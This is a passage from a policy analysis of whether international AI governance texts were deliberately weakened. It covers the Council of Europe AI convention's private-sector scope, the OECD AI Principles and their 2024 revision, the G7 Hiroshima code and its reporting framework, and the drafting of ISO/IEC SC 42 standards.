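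This wording is weaker on private companies than the zero draft. It covers less, because countries no longer have to apply the treaty's specific rules to private companies, and it is less precise, because "other appropriate measures" could mean many things. It is slightly easier to check, since countries have to declare which route they take. The operative verb also became firmer, changing from "undertake to" to "shall", so a count of verbs would have wrongly suggested that the commitment was strengthened.

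The stronger text was also a real option. A chair's first draft may have little support, but full coverage was still under consideration when the last reading began. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews, reports that EU officials wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and to let countries opt out.

The scope clause in the leaked zero draft of the Council of Europe's AI convention covered both the public sector and companies, though the draft had extra requirements for the public sector. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which accompanied the leaked draft, describes it as covering only the public sector. Anyone relying on that description would wrongly conclude that the final treaty extended the rules to companies.

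#### Who pushed for the change

Several accounts describe the United States opposing binding rules for private companies. According to Hoxtell, American negotiators said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed them. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reports an American-led push in June 2023 to exclude private companies. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) describes a stalemate over the same issue in January 2024, when the United States and allies including Israel threatened not to sign.

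There is less written evidence. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), another leaked document, lists no American submission. In its comments, Japan calls the scope "unclear and too broad" but does not single out companies. The case against the United States therefore relies on accounts from participants and journalists, though these accounts agree and the American position was fairly well known.

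The United States had no vote. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* notes that the United States, Canada and Japan were only observers, but that the treaty would have less power and reach without their signatures. Like B and C in the model, the members could have adopted a stricter treaty without the United States, but they chose to keep it in.

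#### Honest limits or a wish to protect companies?

The innocent explanation is that the American government could not promise what it had no power to deliver. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies. The American position followed these legal limits quite closely, since the United States accepted rules for companies working on behalf of public agencies, where Congress had already given the government authority. It also fits this explanation that the United States wanted a stricter treaty in another area. Hoxtell reports that American officials argued for covering national security uses of AI, partly so that governments that abuse human rights could not join without accepting limits on those uses.

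The US rejection of the opt-out that the EU favoured, however, suggests deliberate weakening. If lack of legal power had been the only problem, the United States could have signed the treaty and exempted its companies. Instead, it insisted on a treaty that left companies out unless a country chose to include them. Hoxtell notes that the final arrangement spared the United States the political inconvenience of openly exempting companies from a human rights treaty. The US position is easier to explain if Washington wanted to avoid criticism as well as legal trouble. But a government with a genuine legal problem might also dislike announcing an exemption, so the likelihood ratio in favour of deliberate weakening is perhaps only two or three.

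Closed drafting sessions are weak evidence of deliberate weakening. Statewatch, citing Euractiv, reports that the United States asked for the sessions, which shut out civil society groups, to keep countries' positions from becoming public. A government that planned to weaken the text would want secrecy, but so would many ordinary negotiators. Officials told Hoxtell that they wanted candid talks after a series of leaks. Company representatives said little in the meetings, and fewer of them came after the July 2023 draft. This is weak evidence against corporate pressure, because American companies could have lobbied in Washington instead.

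The record therefore shows dilution and who sponsored it, but does not establish that it was strategic. The United States wanted to avoid a binding duty over its companies, and legal limits and a wish to shield them explain this about equally well. The government's instructions to its negotiators could show which explanation is correct.

The treaty's exemption for national security came from different governments. The zero draft excluded only national defence, while the final text also exempts activities that protect national security. EU governments had insisted on a similar exemption in the EU's own AI Act, and they did not authorise the European Commission to include national security in the treaty. The United States eventually gave way. It is therefore incomplete to say that Europe defended a strong treaty and the United States weakened it.

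#### What the compromise bought

European negotiators had a reasonable case for conceding the point on companies. The AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty required, so a looser treaty took no protection away from people there and might attract countries outside Europe. Several EU governments, including Germany and France, put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text. The final clause also lets countries take on different levels of obligation, which is the flexibility Gilligan describes. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures".

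Civil society groups replied that most of the risks the treaty addresses come from companies' design and use of AI. ARTICLE 19's *Open letter to Council of Europe AI Convention negotiators* urged governments to cover the public and private sectors equally. The Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly, PACE, welcomed the final draft but regretted that it did not treat the two sectors equally.

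Twenty countries and the European Union had signed the compromise treaty by late October 2026, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories include the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom, all of which reportedly wanted the narrower scope. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026. The treaty is not yet binding because it needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe members.

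The EU has declared that it will carry out its treaty obligations on private actors through the AI Act, which it had already passed. When the treaty takes effect, the EU will probably comply with that part from the first day. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would point out that this compliance is little evidence of whether the treaty changed anything.

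## The OECD AI Principles: the experts' proposal, the adopted text and the 2024 revision

The drafting of the OECD AI Principles is less well documented than that of the Council of Europe's treaty. The 2019 text and the 2024 revision are both public and easy to compare. The most important comparison for detecting deliberate weakening is between the experts' proposal of February 2019 and the text that governments adopted on 22 May, but the proposal does not seem to be public.

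### How the text was made

The OECD's digital policy committee agreed in May 2018 to form the expert group, known as AIGO. According to the OECD, the group met twice in Paris, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and finally in Dubai. The committee redrafted the group's "final output document" in consultation with other OECD bodies and approved the result at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019.

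Governments were heavily represented in the expert group, AIGO. The OECD's list of participants names 55 members, of whom 33 represented governments or the European Commission. Business had four seats, trade unions two, civil society two and the technical community one. The other 13 members were invited experts, including staff of DeepMind and OpenAI. A few of the government nominees were academics, but many were officials, and the three American members came from the State Department, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation. AIGO's chair, the South Korean vice-minister Wonki Min, also chaired the committee that later redrafted the proposal. A government that wanted a softer text could therefore have argued for one from the first meeting, and the experts' final document was probably already a compromise.

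### The missing baseline

The OECD published the group's work as *Scoping the OECD AI Principles* in November 2019, six months after the adoption. The abstract lists a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its lifecycle, and says this work "informed" the draft Recommendation. It does not mention a draft of the principles. Definitions affect how many systems a commitment covers, but they are not commitments, so they cannot be compared with a clause on traceability or risk management. Even if the paper did include a draft of the principles, it would be a doubtful baseline, because its editors already knew the final wording.

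Without a comparable draft, no one can score the changes that governments made in 2019, so the first condition for finding strategic dilution, that a stronger text was really available, remains unmet. The committee could still have changed a great deal or very little in the month or so between the Dubai meeting and its special session. Comparing the adopted text with AIGO's final document from February 2019 would show how much changed, and the governments' written comments could show who asked for the changes.

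### What the participants wanted

The participants' public statements are a poorer substitute, but they do show who wanted what.

American officials wanted light regulation. In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Redl at Going Digital*, Redl (2019) told a business audience ten days after the committee had finished that the talks had been "a hard fought negotiation for the United States", with much give-and-take. He did not name the disputed clauses. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, was more specific in a Paris speech that May, reposted by the website LittleSis. He warned against a rush to "onerous and duplicative regulations" and praised the Recommendation for favouring "flexible, light touch policy environments". His description goes further than the text, which asks governments to support "an agile transition" from research to deployment and to review their rules so as to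 encourage innovation and competition. In *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, Alexander (2019), who had been one of AIGO's American members, called the OECD a place to promote "a pro-innovation agenda".

All this fits sincere disagreement at least as well as strategy. The same administration took the same position at home, where its executive order of February 2019 put American leadership in AI first. Kratsios also wanted policy to rest on evidence, and the United States accepted two provisions that could produce some. One said governments should develop comparable measures of AI, and the other required the committee to monitor implementation. However, neither placed a reporting duty on companies, so accepting them put no burden on American firms. In the "hard fought" negotiation, the Americans may have been fighting to remove duties or to add passages on innovation.

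The United States Council for International Business welcomed the principles (USCIB, 2019). It said that its members had "contributed directly" to them, stressed that they "are not prescriptive" and praised their safeguards. Business had four seats in AIGO, two of them held by IBM and Microsoft, so it had both an interest in loose wording and the opportunity to press for it. But a press release issued afterwards does not show that business asked for any particular change.

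Eleven countries that were then EU members had people in AIGO, but statements by EU governments about their aims in these talks are hard to find. The European Commission had its own expert group on trustworthy AI, whose seven key requirements later guided EU legislation. The Commission was evidently willing to consider firmer rules within the EU, but it is unknown whether it proposed any at the OECD.

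Civil society and the unions made the most concrete demands. Rotenberg (2018) spoke to the OECD in November 2018 on behalf of CSISAC, its civil society advisory council. In his talk, *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation*, he called for "red lines", above all a ban on "unitary scoring", in which a government gives each person a single general score. He also recommended a duty to terminate AI systems that humans can no longer control. After the first AIGO meeting, the trade unions' advisory committee, TUAC, issued a statement, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, asking for a right to an explanation, mandatory testing and money to help workers change jobs.

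| Demand | 2019 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unitary scoring (Rotenberg) | absent | absent |
| Termination of systems beyond human control (Rotenberg) | absent | mechanisms to stop harmful systems, "as appropriate" |
| Right to an explanation (TUAC) | a recommendation to give people information, not a right | the same, with an added qualifier |
| Obligatory testing (TUAC) | absent, though AI actors should manage risks systematically | the same |
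| Support for workers (TUAC) | governments should support displaced workers | adds social protection |

The gaps show that advocates did not get everything they wanted, but not that the text was diluted, because nothing indicates that compulsory testing or a ban on scoring ever reached a negotiating draft.

Dixon (2019) saw both stages, as she represented civil society in AIGO and attended the committee's last session on 15 March. In *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final*, she called the final version "strong" and singled out its protections for human rights and privacy. Her statement is full of thanks to her hosts, so it is not a very critical assessment. Still, a privacy advocate who had just watched governments severely weaken the experts' work would probably not have called the result "strong". CSISAC's *OECD Announces AI Principles* (2019) likewise claimed a key role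 for civil society, while noting Rotenberg's view that much more remained to be done. Fortune (2019) called the principles "mostly fluffy stuff", which is a criticism of the adopted text and not evidence about whether an earlier version was stronger.

### What changed in 2024

The 2024 revision can be scored properly because both versions are complete and have the same form. The table includes the OECD's earlier change to the definition of an AI system, made in November 2023.

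| Subject | Change since 2019 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | objectives need not be "human-defined"; outputs now include "content" | coverage +1 |
| Human oversight | safeguards should also address misuse and unintended uses | coverage +1 |
| Plain-language explanations | now for everyone affected, and include data sources, but only "where feasible and useful" | coverage +1, obligation −1 |
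| Information for challenging a result | the clause no longer specifies plain information on factors and logic | precision −1 |
| Stopping harmful systems | new clause | coverage +1 |
| Information integrity | new clause, "where technically feasible" | coverage +1 |
| Risk management | adds human rights, labour rights and intellectual property, but narrows "bias" to "harmful bias" | coverage mixed |
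| Follow-up reports | "regularly" becomes "at least every ten years"; the instruction to "monitor" disappears | precision +1, checking −1 |

The principles for AI actors (those who develop, deploy or operate AI) still use "should". The revision also moved the clauses on traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, without making them stronger or weaker. Overall the text became stronger, mostly because it covers more, so the few changes that weakened it are easy to miss.

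The least obvious changes in the 2024 revision concern explanations of AI results. Under the 2019 text, people harmed by an AI system were to be able to challenge the outcome using "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. The 2024 text moves the plain-language requirement to a clause covering everyone affected and adds "where feasible and useful". People who want to challenge a result are now due only "information" that enables them to do so. The general clause still covers them, but its qualifier gives companies more room to refuse a plain-language explanation. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) describes this change the wrong way round, as a shift from understanding a result to challenging it.

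The narrowing to "harmful bias" has a plausible innocent explanation, since statisticians use "bias" for many harmless things. The OECD (2024) explained in its report to the Council on implementation that the clause should target bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, or that reinforces stereotypes and inequalities. But someone who complains about a biased system may now also have to argue that the bias does harm.

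The new reporting schedule is more precise than the old one, but not very demanding. The OECD's committee must report again by May 2029, and the report after that could come as late as 2039. The wording reads like a standard administrative formula, so the change may be legal tidying. No public evidence connects any of these weaker passages to a particular government or company.

### The clause on stopping harmful systems

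The most important addition for AI safety is that mechanisms "should be in place, as appropriate" so that people can override, repair or safely decommission AI systems as needed if they "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The OECD's report to the Council links the proposal to the debate about humans losing control of AI, a main topic at the Bletchley summit six months earlier.

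The word "should" does little to reduce what the clause adds, because it is the normal verb in an OECD Recommendation and the 2019 text had no such clause. "As appropriate" weakens the clause more, because it allows a developer to decide that no mechanism is needed. The clause also doesn't specify who should provide the mechanisms. The neighbouring clauses on traceability and risk management begin with "AI actors should", but this one states only that mechanisms "should be in place". Elsewhere the Recommendation calls on all AI actors to implement the principles according to their roles, but a hospital and the supplier of its diagnostic system, for example, could each claim that the other was responsible for the off switch.

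The clause is also narrower than the duty Rotenberg had asked for in 2018, which was to terminate a system once humans had lost control of it. Under the OECD text, termination should be possible, but the text doesn't specify who must order it or when.

There are honest reasons for a qualifier. A spelling checker doesn't need an emergency stop, and a developer cannot decommission copies of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Tighter wording could have covered such cases, for instance by asking developers to record why they had left a mechanism out, but no public draft contains such wording.

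The report to the Council, dated 24 April 2024, describes the proposed mechanisms without the words "as appropriate", but the adopted text of 3 May includes them. This difference is too little evidence for an accusation of late weakening, because the report was paraphrasing a proposal and the draft amendment may already have contained the qualifier.

So the 2024 revision is still a gain, though the qualifiers make it smaller. Before 2024, a company with no way to stop a harmful system did not depart from any specific clause. Now it would have to argue that such a mechanism was not appropriate, although nobody has the authority to make it justify itself.

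### What adherents have done

*Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post on the revision, defends the principles' non-binding form by arguing that it lets governments adapt them to national conditions at a manageable pace. It is harder to establish how much governments have done.

The 2024 report to the Council covers 46 adherents, eight of them from outside the OECD. Forty-one had a national AI strategy, compared with only a few countries in 2017. An OECD database listed 850 AI policy initiatives from the adherents and the European Union. The report finds that "evidence indicates progress" on each of the ten principles and recommendations, and concludes that adherents are implementing the Recommendation.

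These figures are weak evidence of the text's effect. National contact points supply the data, and the review counts a strategy whether or not the OECD influenced it. Interest in AI grew so fast after 2017 that many governments would have written one anyway. Better evidence comes from cases where a government names the principles as a source, as Italy, South Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye did for their strategies. The five principles on safety, transparency and the like are largely addressed to those who build and run AI, but the review mostly counts government actions, such as publishing guidelines, which do not show that any company changed a product.

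Adherents that reported problems mainly complained that such broad, value-based principles are difficult to turn into practical measures, and some also lacked expertise or money. Several thought the principles were not enough to deal with AI risks without regulation, and some asked for better monitoring and reporting. Responses to the survey behind these answers were patchy. Seventeen respondents answered the question about the main opportunities of generative AI, and only seven answered the one about its main risks.

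The OECD has since announced a toolkit for "detailed and actionable assessment" of how countries implement the principles (*Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit*, 2024). Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI* describes the toolkit as an initiative led by Costa Rica and aimed especially at countries in the Global South. For companies, the OECD has written due diligence guidance that covers suppliers, developers and users of AI. It also collects the reports that companies submit under the G7's code of conduct.

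### The definition that became law

The part of the Recommendation with the clearest legal effect is its definition of an AI system, rather than any of its principles. According to the report to the Council, both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention adopted the OECD's updated definition. The definition in a voluntary text therefore helps determine which products a binding European law covers. The OECD says the United States and the United Nations also use the definition in their frameworks or guidance.

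This gave participants a stronger reason to fight over the definition than over the verbs in the principles. The 2019 definition covered systems that pursue "human-defined objectives", so a company might have argued that it excluded a model that had picked up objectives in training. The 2023 version covers "explicit or implicit objectives" and expressly includes systems that generate content. The OECD gave technical accuracy as its reason for the change. Whatever bargaining preceded it, the new definition made it harder for developers to claim that their systems were exempt.

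## The G7 Hiroshima process: from a code of conduct to company reports

The G7's code of conduct is more detailed than the OECD AI Principles it builds on, and it addresses only organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The governments wrote it quickly. Leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023, in response to the spread of generative AI. In September their digital ministers committed to drawing up guiding principles, and on 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed the 11 finished principles and a code that expands them into 11 actions for developers.

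### What survives of the drafts

A little of the September wording is public. The ministers suggested that developers could report on their models' abilities and limits, "ensuring sufficient transparency", according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). Under the final code, developers should do this "to support ensuring sufficient transparency". The new wording is slightly weaker, but developers should still report the same things, and the code also adds accountability as an aim. The September phrase was also only one of several possibilities listed, so it is a poor baseline.

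The European Commission published the *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* on 13 October, after G7 ministers had agreed to consult on it. The consultation lasted one week. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles* reports that the draft already had 11 principles, and the first six in its summary match the first six actions of the final code. The negotiators therefore kept at least those subjects, but the summary is not detailed enough to tell whether they softened any verbs. The code does not seem to have had a public draft, although Reuters saw a copy shortly before the leaders adopted it.

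Monitoring was an open question during the talks. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Commission's survey asked what a mechanism for monitoring compliance should look like. In the final G7 code, the governments "commit to develop proposals" for monitoring tools that help organisations stay accountable. They then encourage organisations to support monitoring mechanisms "which we may explore to develop". The first phrase is at step 5 on the ladder of verbs and the second is at step 1. This looks like a compromise between governments that wanted monitoring and those that did not, but no public account seems to name either group.

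The governments' general positions are better known. Tech Newsday's *G7 to agree on code of conduct for AI developers* (2023) contrasts the EU's regulatory line with the more hands-off approach of Japan and the United States. This suggests that Japan and the United States might have resisted monitoring, but Japan later became one of the main promoters of the reporting framework. The EU needed a strict code less because it was about to pass a binding law.

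### How strong the code is

The seven measures can show how strong the code's actions are, but without an earlier draft to compare, they can't show whether those actions became weaker. The table rates three of the more specific actions, all of which address the same developers and give no third party any authority.

| Measure | Action 3: public reporting | Action 6: security | Action 7: marking AI content |
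|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | "should" (4) | "should" (4) for guarding model weights, "may" (1) for some other measures | "should" (4) for identifying the model, "should endeavor" (3) for detection tools |
| Precision | high: a report for each significant new release, with suggested contents | medium: limited access to weights, in an "appropriately secure" environment | medium: the data should identify the service or model |
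| Coverage | all significant new releases | the whole life of a system | content from the developer's own systems, where technically feasible |
| Deadline | none, but reports should stay up to date | none, but developers should review their measures regularly | none |
| Checking | the public can read the reports | nothing for outsiders | users can look for the marks |

Action 3 is the most specific because outsiders can see whether a company released a major model without a report. Action 6 matters at least as much for safety, since anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without the developer's safeguards. But outsiders cannot check whether a company follows Action 6, and "appropriately secure" is the kind of phrase that ISO and IEC forbid in a requirement.

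In several places the code uses stronger verbs than "should". For example, organisations "commit to" invest in tools for reducing risks. That would be step 5 on the ladder if any company had signed the code, but governments wrote these sentences on the companies' behalf. The wording may come from pledges that companies had made at the White House that July. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* notes that the code builds on those pledges.

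CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, a paper by a Washington think tank that the Japanese government helped to fund, judged the code's 11 actions too vague for developers to implement without further detail. It also reported that members of the European Parliament wanted to develop the code until companies that followed it could be presumed to comply with the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, which would have given the voluntary code legal weight.

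### From recommendations to questions

The governments took 15 months to keep their promise on monitoring. In March 2024 G7 ministers committed to developing monitoring mechanisms and asked the OECD for help. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the task was to monitor the code's "voluntary application" by organisations that chose to adopt it. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer, and the OECD launched the final version in February 2025.

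Companies had a large part in writing the questions. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, list 17 organisations that helped to shape the framework, of which 14 are companies or parts of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Pilot participants wanted fewer repetitive questions and worried about the confidentiality of their answers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase*. These are ordinary complaints about a reporting form, but comparing the pilot version with the final one would show whether any demanding questions were removed too.

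The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections, covering topics including how a company identifies risks, tests its models, protects model weights, handles incidents and labels AI content. Most of the questions are recommendations from the code rephrased as questions. Under the code, developers should publish a report for every significant release. On the form, they state whether they publish such reports and how often they update them, and they can complete the form even if they answer "no".

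The 2025 questionnaire also does not mention chemical and biological weapons, offensive hacking or models that copy themselves, all of which developers are to pay attention to under Action 1 of the code. It asks how the company classifies risks and leaves the choice of risks to the company.

These omissions do not strictly dilute the code, because it remains in place and a questionnaire is a different kind of document. Under the framework, companies also now publish answers that the code alone did not require. But the framework produces little information on the dangers that most concerned the code's drafters, unless companies volunteer it.

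### What happens to a company that does not report

A company that never reports faces no penalty. The OECD's website lists companies that do report, with their names and logos, under the "HAIP Brand". The listing is not an endorsement or a certification that a company follows the code.

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the company is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true, which the company attests to itself. The OECD may delist a company that misses the yearly update, ignores a request for more information, gives false information or acts contrary to its report. But the OECD does not investigate, so someone else would have to discover a false answer.

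The reports also lack the legal effect that the European parliamentarians had hoped for. The OECD now warns on its page of submitted reports that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

As of 30 November, that page listed 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft reported in both years. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not filed again after more than 12 months. Meta, Mistral and xAI have never reported, although Meta and Mistral helped to shape the framework. Chinese developers cannot take part, because an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or its AI partnership, or adheres to the OECD's AI Principles.

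### What the reports contain

The OECD (2025) concluded from the first 20 reports that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, but this relies on the companies' own accounts. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) notes that the reports varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure, and that companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Binding European law may therefore be shaping the voluntary reports more than the reverse.

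*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough outside study. It draws on 24 reports, a survey of 110 people and interviews with some of those involved. Nine of the reports came from Japan and seven from the United States. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed company policies with details of particular models, and only one concentrated on specific models. Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave results such as error rates, and many did not distinguish current practices from planned ones.

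The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's at 10 pages, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. Length is a poor guide to openness, because about a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents. But links make the reports difficult to compare, and a company can change the linked page later. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under heavy public scrutiny may give less detail in the form itself, even though they have the staff to give more.

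There is some evidence that reporting changes what companies do internally. Ema and colleagues interviewed staff at 11 organisations, seven Japanese and four American, out of the first 19 to report. Many said that preparing the answers had improved coordination between departments. The interviewees had chosen to take part and had usually written the report themselves, so they may have overrated its value.

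Ema and colleagues also found the clearest sign of resistance to stronger scrutiny. When they showed a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some participants objected strongly. A crude ranking could mislead readers and drive companies away from a voluntary scheme, and it could also embarrass the companies at the bottom. But the ranking was an academic proposal, and no government had put it into a negotiating text.

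Companies tend to leave out the gravest risks when they can choose what to disclose. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed at the time. The paper recommends asking every company about a standard set of risks, which would close the gap in the Hiroshima questionnaire.

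### The May 2026 update

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May. The new form is more structured, with less free text, and has different questions for model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI. It also covers newer technology such as AI agents. The main aim was to attract more organisations, especially small and medium-sized ones.

On the seven measures, version 2.0 covers more addressees and is somewhat more precise, since it is clearer which questions apply to each company. Bogen and colleagues had recommended both changes. They had also called for stronger verification, which version 2.0 does not provide. Saeri and colleagues still describe the framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified".

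More than 50 organisations promised to report under the new version, but only about 20 had done so by 30 November. Mistral, Amazon and Capgemini were among those that had not. The pledge had no firm deadline, although reports had to arrive by 1 September to count in the OECD's next review. Participation did broaden in 2026, as ten of that year's 35 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency, compared with none the year before. But many of the new participants are small firms that do not build advanced models, so the rising total is little evidence of whether the organisations the code was originally written for follow it.

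### What the leaders agreed at Évian

G7 digital ministers still supported the process in May 2026, when they issued a declaration commending the revised framework and calling it a "key multi-stakeholder platform". Less than three weeks later, the G7 leaders met at Évian, France, but their texts do not mention the Hiroshima process, even where they discuss advanced AI.

The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) asks finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI. It also asks the G7's cyber experts to share more information on frontier models (the most capable ones) and to identify good practices, "as appropriate". Neither request places an expectation on developers.

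The leaders' other main passage on AI comes from a G7 call on protecting children online. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, writes that they unanimously agreed to share data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. But the sentence in the call says only that research and policy benefit from such standards, and it ends "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". The leaders do promise to work with others to support the research, and they asked their ministers to assess progress by the end of the year. They did not agree on common tests for dangerous capabilities, or on who would run them.

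The omission of Hiroshima is weak evidence that the G7 had decided to abandon it. The leaders issued no general declaration on AI, where it would naturally have appeared. They were also preoccupied with access to American models, because on 12 June the US government had imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and the company had shut them down worldwide. According to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026), the leaders discussed common principles for access but did not agree on a joint declaration.

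### The executives' proposal

On the last day of the summit, about a dozen technology executives had lunch with the leaders. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and impartially analyze models' capabilities and risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted the United States to lead a coalition on AI rules and standards. The lunch produced no binding commitments. President Macron said afterwards that several democracies would start building a platform for common AI standards in the following months.

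On paper, Altman's forum would go further than the Hiroshima process. Independent analysts could contradict a company's account of its own model, while the OECD's staff do not. That would strengthen delegation and checking. A shared test would also make companies' results comparable.

Whether it would work this way depends on who writes the tests. The companies know the most about their models, and a committee without them might set tests that are useless or easy to pass. But a company that helps to write a test also has an interest in passing it. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. That board's members are finance ministries, central banks, regulators and international bodies. Banks can comment on its proposals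 but are not members. If governments followed this model, companies would have less of a role in drafting than they had in the Hiroshima framework. Making the companies members would instead formalise the influence they already have.

The executives also had commercial reasons to propose common standards. Five days after Washington cut off access to two of a rival's models, OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that he hoped common standards would help to ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". An agreed test could protect companies against sudden bans and conflicting national rules. It could also protect the public, so the commercial motive does not show whether the proposal is meant to weaken commitments. Most of what is known about Altman's proposal comes from OpenAI, and there is no draft text, so for now it neither strengthens nor weakens any commitment.

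### Emptied, upheld or neglected?

The Hiroshima code was voluntary from the start, and there is no sign that anyone has removed its substance since. The only documented softening is the change from "ensuring" to "to support ensuring", and nobody has shown who wanted it or why. The contradictory sentences on monitoring are more suspicious, but no stronger draft has become public, and the governments later did what they had promised in the firmer sentence. The case therefore does not meet the conditions for strategic dilution.

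The OECD and G7 ministers have kept the reporting going for two years, within the process's modest limits, and Bogen and colleagues count 57 countries in a group of supporters. But the G7 leaders neglected the process at Évian, and developers as large as Meta and xAI can ignore the framework without penalty. Governments could fix this without a stronger code by asking the companies that have not reported to do so and paying someone to check the answers.

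## ISO/IEC SC 42: who writes the AI standards and what the standards require

A company that follows a certifiable SC 42 standard can hire an outside auditor to check its compliance and then show customers the certificate, while a company that follows the G7 code can only describe what it does. The standards' wording therefore has more practical effect than the code's, but outsiders can see much less of how the drafters of the standards chose it.

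ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is large and growing. Its *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) lists more than 800 experts, 32 published documents and 44 projects in progress. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* (2026), a study of how the EU tries to steer standards bodies, reports that by November 2025 SC 42 had a combined 82 published and planned documents and 51 national bodies as full participants.

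### From proposal to publication

A project usually starts when a national body submits a proposal with a title, a scope and a type of document. National bodies vote on whether to begin, and they nominate experts to do the work. The experts write drafts in a working group under a project editor, and a convenor judges when they have reached consensus. National bodies then comment on a committee draft, and later comment and vote on an enquiry draft. If there is a final vote, they can only accept or reject the text. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025) says an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months.

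| Stage | How the wording can soften | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The proposer chooses guidance instead of requirements, or a narrow scope | The title, once the project starts |
| Working draft | The first author leaves out a demanding rule | Nothing |
| Committee draft | National bodies ask for changes, and the working group accepts some | Nothing |
| Enquiry draft | National bodies make their approval depend on changes | The draft, where a national body opens it to public comment |
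| Final draft | Hardly at all, since only editorial changes remain possible | The published standard, usually for a fee |

The type of document matters most because it limits all later decisions about the text. Some SC 42 standards set requirements, while others only give guidance, which an organisation cannot fail to meet. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that a draft on human oversight of AI systems, which went to its enquiry vote on 24 November 2025, is guidance. If its sponsors ever considered requirements, they decided against them before there was a draft to compare with later versions.

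A weak type of document can also be a first step towards a stronger one, as happened with SC 42's work on bias. In 2021 SC 42 published a Technical Report on the subject, which cannot contain requirements. The report treated bias as a special case of inaccuracy and did not deal directly with fairness. In 2024 SC 42 followed it with a Technical Specification, which gives ways to measure and treat unwanted bias in systems that sort or predict. Technical Specifications may contain requirements, and ISO uses them where experts do not yet agree on the technical details.

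Whoever supplies the first text in a working group has an advantage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, says that drafting often begins with an open call for contributions, and that companies can offer their internal policies. His account appears in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group identified editors for seven ISO/IEC standards relevant to the EU's work. Six represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. An editor cannot impose a text on the other members. But if the first draft reflects a company's existing practice, the committee may never write a stronger one, and a comparison of drafts would show no weakening.

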